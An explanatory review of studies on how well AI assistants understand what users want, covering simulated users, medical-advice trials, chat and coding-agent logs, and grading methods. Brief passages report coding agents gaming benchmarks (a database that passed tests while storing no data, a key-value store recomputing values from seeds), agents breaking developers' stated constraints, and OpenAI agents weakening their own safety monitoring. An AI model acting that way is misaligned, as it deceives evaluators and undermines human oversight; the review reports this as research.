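When GPT-4o simulated users, only 1% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's turns. It used words like "please" and "sorry" in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated users also complained less. When the assistant opened the wrong flight booking, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, in a similar situation, apologised and suggested something else the assistant could do.

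Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the assistant in "easy mode". The assistant has less to find out when the simulated customer volunteers details early, and less to repair when the customer responds to a mistake by suggesting another approach. In Clark and Brennan's terms, simulated users take on more of the collaborative effort than real users do.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary these habits separately to test which of them raises the success rate. Participants may also have lowered the rate by overlooking parts of their instructions.

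### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulated users with people, the researchers combined six measures into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: style of communication, how much information the user gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of several simple statistics, such as the share of polite turns. If a statistic is *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is

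100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Its share of very short turns scores only about 7.

For the fifth measure, which compares outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and, for each band, calculated the gap between the assistant's success rates with the model and with people. They averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks, to get the calibration error, and subtracted it from 100. The sixth measure is how closely the model's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversations. The index is the unweighted average of the six measures.

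The "people" column compares the groups of participants with one another, which gives a realistic ceiling.

| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
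| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the bottom, but it matched people's outcomes as closely as the groups of people matched each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be the better simulated user for someone who only wants to know how often an assistant will succeed, even if it doesn't sound like a customer. The index is more useful for testing whether an assistant can cope with terse or vague customers, but even then the separate measures are more informative than their average. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

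Some of the measures are also rough. The measure of users' reactions to errors counts words of frustration, accusations and changes of plan in every user turn, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models trained specially to imitate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67. The assistant succeeded less often with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their instructions, not to realism.

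Asking a model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem either. In a trial with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. As intended, it became less polite and withheld more information, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

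### The database and the customer

The researchers compared the participants' ratings of each conversation with the database check, and the two hardly agreed. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. If both figures count success in the same way, participants were no more likely to report success when the check passed (67%) than when it failed (71%).

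Refusals account for some of the disagreement. In the survey, participants could answer that company policy prevented the assistant from doing what they asked, and that the assistant had explained this clearly. Of the conversations they described this way, 81% passed the check, so the assistant had usually done the right thing even though the customer did not get what they wanted.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the results that the check misses much of what users care about. The results support this for the quality of the conversation, since ratings of qualities such as efficiency were nearly the same whether the check passed or failed. They support it less clearly for task success, because customers can't see the database. A customer who asks for the cheapest lamp may be satisfied even if the assistant orders the second cheapest. The check would catch this mistake, but it can also fail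 an assistant that found another acceptable solution, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

Simulated users' ratings are not a good substitute for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as far more human-like than the participants did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again and slightly lower ratings for task success.

### Which people?

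A simulated user may resemble some people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) compared participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants from the other countries were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people.

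Each participant completed four retail tasks from a set of 18, with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the set, the researchers first ran every candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They then picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from no successful runs to five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

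| Participants | Success rate | Points below the simulated 50% | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 9.0 | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two American groups was not. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI, and among people over 55 it was 19 points. Race and dialect varied together in this design, so the study can't show whether the participants' wording caused the gap. The 50% success rate with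 the simulated user was about right for Standard American English speakers but more than 10 points too high for the other group.

The assistant succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time overall, about 5 points below its success rate with the simulated user. This gap is smaller than the calibration error of 15.1 points because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors partly cancelled out. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

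Some of this error would appear even if the simulated user were a perfect copy of a person. An assistant that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so a set of tasks chosen because the assistant failed them five times will include some that it failed by chance. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated user to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. This problem doesn't explain the gap between the American groups, because their tasks came from the same set.

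The choice of simulated user also affects the results. The same assistant had a success rate of 67.0% across all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

As in the larger study, the simulated users were too polite. They used polite words in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. They also asked questions in 19% of their turns, compared with 10% for people overall and 4% for the Nigerian participants. Attempts to correct the simulated user again had mixed results. Limiting its politeness reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving it an Indian name and home city brought it closer to Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city moved it further from Kenyan participants.

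### Whose mistake was it?

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was to blame.

| Cause of failure (number of conversations) | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User | 28 | 18 |
| Assistant | 11 | 22 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 4 |

An assistant's lower success rate with people therefore reflects users' errors as well as its own misunderstandings. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the users' errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and following only part of the instructions. A good assistant should handle ambiguity, perhaps by asking a clarifying question, but it cannot act on a request that the user forgot to make.

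Such lapses happen partly because participants are pursuing somebody else's goal. In one task, they play a customer who wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home, and their instructions cover what to do if no suitable keyboard is available. A participant might skip the thermostat, whereas a customer who had bought the wrong one would probably remember it. But real customers don't have their wishes written out in front of them, and may not have decided what they would accept instead. The gap between simulated users and actual customers could therefore be larger or smaller than these studies suggest. Most of the participants were also people who take online studies for money, and they may be more patient with an odd computer system than the public, or more anxious to finish.

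### Medical advice

People seeking medical advice often don't know which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when such people consult a language model.

A study gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

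The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play patients who consulted them.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who used their usual methods, chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, even though the models could nearly always name one.

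The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. When a model did mention one, people left it out of their answers about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that people listed, 39% were right, so people were only slightly better than the models at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

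To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those. One person with gallstone symptoms didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

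Two other participants had the headache scenario, which describes bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present these as inconsistent answers to similar messages, but GPT-4o was right to respond to the warning sign. It should have asked the first participant how the headache had started.

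These people clearly wanted to know what was wrong and what to do about it, so the experiment is mainly a test of conversational grounding. A model could fail it while understanding their intent perfectly well. Doctors learn to draw out facts that patients don't think to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. The paper argues that benchmarks skip this stage because someone has already written up the case.

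Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the results. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from medical licensing exams and found little relation between those scores and how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases the model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

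The simulated patients were not much more help. They overestimated people's success, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores were weakly related to people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions people named. These last two results are much less certain than the overestimate, because with only ten scenarios per model, the experiment might have missed a moderate relation.

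### Newer models

The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and assistants have improved a great deal since. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the version tested, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help with the first breakdown, in which people left out important symptoms, but may help less with the second, in which people were given the right answer and didn't use it.

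*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives some evidence about later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It partly replicates a different study of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The five main models averaged 63.6% with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages worded as a patient might write them, so ordinary phrasing did not in itself lower their scores. But no patients took part, so the test could not show whether a worried person would have mentioned the decisive symptom or followed the advice.

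Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment were reading about someone else's symptoms. If a model asks whether the pain gets worse when they lie down and the scenario doesn't mention it, they have to guess or say they don't know, while someone who is actually ill could answer. Repeating the experiment with current models would not remove this limitation, which becomes more important as models ask more questions.

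## Records of deployed assistants

Logs are stored records of conversations with deployed assistants, including those in which people ask about their own symptoms. Unlike participants in an experiment, these people pursue their own goals, decide for themselves how much effort an answer is worth, and change their minds when they like.

τ-bench can compare an order with the customer's instructions, but a log contains only what the user typed, so researchers have to infer what the user wanted, mostly from later complaints and corrections. This works well when a user gets Python code and replies that she meant JavaScript, but it fails when a dissatisfied user says nothing. It can also mislead researchers when a user corrects an assistant that had understood the original request.

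### Users who say nothing

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The users in this collection let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Claude labeled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign of a problem. One common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the reply serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither the user nor the assistant remarks on it.

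The 79% is partly due to many conversations being short. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so they couldn't complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an open sign fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures still had no open sign, but that was almost guaranteed because the original users never saw the new replies.

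Labelling a silent mismatch also requires guessing a goal that the user never confirmed. Two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both worked from the same short report on each conversation, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof chose the reports because agreement was higher. The shared report may have produced some of that agreement, and two models can agree and still be wrong about what the user wanted.

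### Checking for understanding

Researchers don't need to know a user's goal to count how often an assistant tries to check it. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three "grounding acts", which are moves that help people build common ground:

- **Clarification:** asking what an earlier message meant.
- **Follow-up:** asking for more information about something the other person said.
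- **Acknowledgement:** showing understanding, as with "I see".

An assistant can use either kind of question to find out what someone wants.

The study used 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations, all between people, not logs of assistants. Whenever the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the person's message and GPT-3.5's. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and said it was a big responsibility.

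The table gives the share of turns that contained each act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

| Act | Emotional support | English lessons | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.0%, 11.6% | 8.2%, 1.7% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9%, 1.1% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% |
| Clarification | 3.1%, 0% | 3.8%, 0.6% | 0.3%, 0% |

The researchers calculated that the model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely, and it almost disappeared for follow-up questions in the English lessons. The acknowledgement figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted only messages that contained nothing but an acknowledgement. They counted a teacher's message that just said "I see", but not a long model reply that began with the same words.

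Frequency alone is a poor measure, since an assistant that asks a question every time would be tiresome. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured whether the model used each act in the same places as the person did. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the emotional-support conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifications. People compared with other people scored 0.36, 0.30 and 0.48. People often disagree about when to ask, so no model should have to match one person's choices exactly, but GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other.

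When prompted to use more of these acts, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, compared with 28% for humans, but it still asked for clarification in only about 1%.

They partly blame preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between possible answers, and conclude that it makes grounding acts rarer. When they compared two versions of the Mistral model on the emotional-support conversations, follow-ups fell from 20% of turns to 16% after preference training, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The clearest sign of harm in this comparison is that the model agreed less with people about when to use each of the three acts.

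### Who asks whom

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, applied similar measures to real logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, in which crowdworkers talked to other people playing the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

The paper reports that models were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. The people in this comparison were the models' own users, whose role differs from an assistant's. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the logs are not evidence that models ask for clarification less often than a human assistant would.

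The evidence on follow-ups is better. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, whereas users in MultiWOZ made 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Some difference is expected because a user's follow-up can be another request, such as asking for a longer story, but the models still took far less initiative than people in the same role. They often wrote more instead. Shaikh and colleagues found that 45% of the models' turns went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. A long reply can cover several possible meanings, as with the baker's cupcakes, but it leaves the user to find the useful part.

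The models also acknowledged users very often, which seems to contradict the 2024 study. The results probably differ because the later study counted repeating part of the request as acknowledgment, as in "I can help you write a story." Such a phrase is easy to produce and is weak evidence that the model has understood what sort of story the user wants.

Users of the two chatbots corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. The tasks were also different, so the models may not explain the whole gap. In WildChat, 12% of first turns contained a correction or a reworded request. After one such turn, the next contained another 30% of the time. A first misunderstanding may make later ones more likely, or some requests may be harder to get right.

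Counting within single conversations also misses users who retry a request in a new one. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half-hour. A conversation that seems to have ended well may therefore have ended because the user gave up on it.

The researchers turned some of these logs into RIFTS, a static test of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or follow up. The test checks whether an assistant asks the right kind of question first, or answers directly when no question is needed. The assistants tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were right on about 96% of the messages that called for a direct answer and about 2% of those that called for a question.

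The 2% shows a strong habit of answering, but not every answer was a mistake. "What causes tailbone pain?" is among the messages classified as requiring a clarifying question, though a short list of causes would be a sensible reply. The predictions behind the test were also weak. The predicting model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers kept only messages that it had predicted correctly and confidently.

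### Sessions on a working platform

Zhang and colleagues, who built Drift-Bench++, wanted to know whether the faulty requests and changing goals in their benchmark also occur in practice. They examined 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from an unnamed platform where people give long tasks to agents that can use browsers, files and other tools. The platform had already recorded what each user seemed to want, including unstated requirements, and had scored the results. Two language models judged whether a user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Approvals and information that the agent had asked for did not count.

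Among the sessions on which both judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted. All the benchmark's main kinds of fault and goal change appeared. This is good evidence that the benchmark's difficulties occur in real use, but it doesn't mean that agents misread 23.7% of their users.

Some of these users had changed their minds. The analysis also covered only sessions with at least two messages from the user, which leaves out people who were satisfied at once and people who gave up after one reply. The percentage applies only to sessions on which the judges agreed, and the description of the analysis doesn't say how many there were. If they agreed on 10,000, for example, then 2,370 of those were misaligned, and anywhere from none to all of the other 6,596 could have been too. The rate for the whole set would then be between 14% and 54%.

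The misaligned sessions also involved more tool calls and received lower scores than the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misalignment adds work and lowers quality. It probably does, since an agent that starts on the wrong job has to redo some of the work. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because they need more tool calls and are more likely to go badly. They also take more messages, which gives users more chances to correct something. The scores also partly measure misalignment, because the platform rates whether the agent kept to the user's constraints, among other things.

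Comparing sessions of equal difficulty would help separate these explanations, and the platform recorded difficulty. The researchers call the comparison sessions "matched" but do not say what they matched them on. Company policy prevents them from releasing the data, so outsiders cannot run the comparison or check the judges' labels.

### Programmers and their agents

Better records exist for coding agents, because some programmers publish their sessions alongside their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, logged by a tool that open-source developers had installed. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against finished work in 45.7%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

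Sometimes the agent had clearly misread the request. One user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Most pushback is harder to interpret. It includes reports that the code doesn't work, but an agent can understand what someone wants and still write a program that crashes. Even the category called "correction" includes users who changed the requirements halfway through. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on what kind it was. The 45.7% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often users pushed back, not as a measure of how often the agent misunderstood them.

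The collection probably omits some of the worst sessions, because the log is lost when a user abandons the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues rated the average session 73 out of 100 for success, and calculated that the average would be 59 if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

The 3% also understates how often agents give users a chance to correct them. Claude Code can write out a plan before it changes any code. Finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users often read the plan and then redirected the agent. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agent had presented its understanding and the user had declined to accept it, so the plan served the same purpose as a clarification question.

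### Why the agent got it wrong

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 20,574 coding sessions to study why agents depart from what developers ask for or intend. GPT-5.4 identified episodes in which a developer's pushback showed that this had happened. A second pass discarded almost half of these as poorly supported, leaving 16,118 episodes.

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. More than two-thirds of those sessions came from an early release of Baumann and colleagues' collection, where users push back in nearly half of all turns. One reason for the ninefold difference is that Tang and colleagues count each episode once, even if the developer complains repeatedly. They also require evidence that the agent departed from the developer's wishes, so a change of mind should not count. Neither figure is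 simply the rate at which agents misunderstand people.

Agents misread the developer's intent in 27% of episodes and broke a constraint the developer had stated in 38%. An episode could have more than one label. In a typical misreading, the agent filled a gap in the request with a reasonable guess. For example, one developer asked for pagination, which splits a long list into parts, and wanted separate pages, but the agent made a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

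Tang and colleagues traced only 15% of all episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. Clarification questions would be most useful in those episodes, so asking more questions might not prevent most breakdowns. The 15% estimate is uncertain because GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the human ones only 72% of the time, and it could not determine the cause from the log in 27% of episodes.

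In 91% of the episodes that developers and agents visibly resolved, the developer had to push back. This is weak evidence about whether agents can correct themselves, because the study included an episode only if a developer had objected to something. When an agent noticed its own mistake in time, the developer would usually not have objected, so the study would have missed it.

The broken constraints are the hardest to interpret as evidence about understanding. If a developer tells an agent not to mark tasks as done without approval and it does so anyway, it may have misread the instruction, lost track of it or gone ahead despite it. More serious cases can be just as unclear. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.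 OpenAI suggested the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

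## Deciding what the person wanted and scoring the answer

To judge whether an agent misread a developer, researchers have to decide what the developer wanted. They can assign the goal in advance, ask the developer, have annotators read the conversation, or rely on whether the developer accepted the result.

| Source | Main advantage | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | The tester knows it exactly | Participants forget parts of it, and it omits wishes a real person would have |
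| The person's own report | She has the most direct knowledge | She may not know, may revise her account afterwards, or may only report how pleased she is |
| An annotator's reading | It works on any stored conversation | Annotators have to guess, often with hindsight |
| Acceptance of the result | It costs little to record | She may overlook a fault or settle for less |

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) assigns goals to simulated users who need help from online tools. In one problem, the user asks when the "big game" is, and the assistant has to find out that she means a Lakers basketball game in October. A language model wrote the question and the hidden details together, so the answer key is exact. But no real person wanted to see this game, so there is no fact about whether the user would have liked another game more.

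*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) starts with complete requests and removes the part that identifies the task, for example by changing "summarize" to "work on". This method also provides a clear answer key, the original request, but the requests people leave vague may differ from the ones they spell out.

Annotators agree fairly well about what kind of request a message is. Two of Baumann and colleagues' annotators each sorted 90 coding prompts into seven categories, and they agreed on 68. It is harder to judge whether the person got what she wanted. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a chatbot had completed the user's task in only 62% of the conversations they checked (kappa 0.25).

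Hindsight makes annotation easier. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) reports that a model matched experts' labels for the intent of a user's message 88% of the time when it could see the message, and 71% when it had to predict the intent from the conversation so far. An annotator who reads the whole log has a similar advantage over the assistant, which had to act before the later messages arrived. It makes sense to use the whole log to decide what the user wanted, but only the part before the assistant acted to decide whether it could have known.

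The assistant's replies can also mislead annotators. To avoid this, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes inferring the goals of 199,249 conversations from the users' messages alone. However, a message such as "yes, the second one" means very little without the reply it answers.

Research on emotion is another reason to be cautious about outsiders' judgments of what a person wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that the emotions people and language models attributed to writers matched the writers' own reports poorly or only fairly well. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a customer-service study, annotators sometimes saw desire when participants had reported feeling neutral. Goals may be easier to read than feelings, because people usually state at least part of a goal.

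A person's acceptance of an answer is also an unreliable sign of success. Participants playing τ-bench customers reported success in most of the conversations that failed the database check. Acceptance can also hide a change of goal. The annotators in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) scored old technical-support chats, and when an experienced helper proposed a different solution, they measured success by progress towards the new goal. This is reasonable if the person asking had changed her mind, but it also credits a helper who talked her out of what she wanted.

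### Goals that form during the conversation

Sometimes none of these sources has the answer at the start, because the person has not yet formed the goal. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that realises it wants human approval for large refunds only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but when the assistant asks what tone she wants, she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants something personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

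They model this by letting the user's set of wishes grow. If *I*ₜ is what she knows she wants at turn *t*, then

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {refinements of *I*ₜ that the assistant's reply brings up}

where ∪ means that the new wishes join the old ones. A user who knows that she wants a poem about a pet cannot answer "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat may show her that she wants a cat.

In simulations, prompting a Llama model to help users discover their goals made it ask more clarification questions, and the share of goals that simulated users discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The same prompt led a Qwen model to offer concrete options, and the share discovered in a creative writing task rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The simulation's design partly explains this contrast, because simulated users cannot answer a broad question about a goal they have not discovered. A study with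 75 crowdworkers provides better evidence. They were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model that Kim and colleagues had trained on such simulations than with the comparison models.

The simulated user still has fixed wishes to discover, because a language model derived them from a finished story, article or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may start with no preference and form a goal from what the assistant offers. The assistant then helps set the standard for its own work, so the person's approval at the end is weak evidence that it served them well. A stronger check would be to show them results from other conversations and ask which they prefer.

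### A database that stored no data

Even when the goal is clear, many responses can meet it. A program can check the result regardless of how the assistant reached it, but it can test only what the tester thought to check.

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests even though it had stopped storing data.

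Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, describe an agent that exploited a benchmark while building a key-value store, which saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The benchmark used a formula to produce each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test requested it. Every answer was correct. A human reviewer, surprised by the speed, read the code and found the trick.

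The saving could be large. In one of the project's example specifications, the memory limit is 8 gigabytes, but the 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take up 25 gigabytes. The seeds would take up only 4 gigabytes.

Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever its users give it, and the test used predictable values, unlike those real users would enter. Closing one gap would leave the other open. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values and checking that the data survives a restart. Either would have caught this trick, but testers usually think of such checks only after seeing such a trick.

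Automated checks can also reject good work. Audits of SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, found tests that failed valid fixes. Checks can accept faulty work too. Even in the screened version of SWE-bench, 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

### Rubrics, raters and model judges

No program can check whether an essay is emotionally restrained. For goals like this, testers often ask a grader either to score each quality on a list, called a rubric, or to give an overall rating.

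Gholami and colleagues had a model judge score nine assistants on a rubric covering consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and separately judge whether each assistant had fully met each request. The two resulting rankings were only weakly correlated (0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings). GPT-5.4-mini came first on the rubric but second to last on requests fully met, at 56%. It did well on efficiency because it made the fewest tool calls, and on consistency because its answers matched what the tools had returned. On one problem, it scored 0.925 out of 1 on the rubric but failed all three requests.

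Human raters don't provide a uniform standard either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of conversations and chose which system would satisfy the user more. They agreed with each other in 47% of ratings and with model judges in 59%. Part of the disagreement arose because people called 22% of the pairs a tie, while the model judges called very few.

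These raters were guessing at somebody else's satisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' scores with 90 users' own ratings of the replies they had received. Scores from judges that knew nothing about the user correlated only 0.13 to 0.21 with those ratings. Reusing a score the same user had given in an earlier conversation, without judging the new reply, gave a correlation of 0.33. A judge with a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36. All these judges used a small model, and stronger ones did somewhat better on a subset of the users. Satisfaction is also different from being understood, since a strict user may give a reply three out of five even when the model understood exactly what she wanted.

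Model judges are more consistent when they answer specific questions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that three judges agreed closely (a kappa of 0.835) over 77,481 decisions about individual items. They ranked the models almost identically and did not significantly favour models from their own families. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a judge agreed with people more about whether messages sounded natural (0.70) than about whether a whole dialogue was coherent (0.51). But judges can agree and still be wrong about the user, as with the failure labels for WildChat.

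### EYT-Bench

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, compared a judge's impressions with a more objective measure. In their test, EYT-Bench, 17 models each held 200 conversations with simulated users. Before each reply, the model picked labels for the user's stated intent, underlying intent and emotion, for which the simulated user had privately recorded the correct answers. A judge then scored the replies for qualities such as empathy and decided whether the user had reached their final goal.

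The researchers drew the users from two sets of profiles. With the free-text profiles, 15 of the 17 models scored between 63 and 73 out of 100 for empathy, while accuracy on underlying intent ranged from 8% to 80%. Gong and colleagues describe the gap as up to ninefold and conclude that the leading models differ in how well they track users rather than in how pleasant they seem. The results for five of the models suggest that this conclusion is too simple.

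| Model | Stated intent (12 options) | Underlying intent (8 options) | Emotion (15 options) | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 47% | 42% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14% | 13% | 13% | 81% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 9% | 8% | 9% | 89% |

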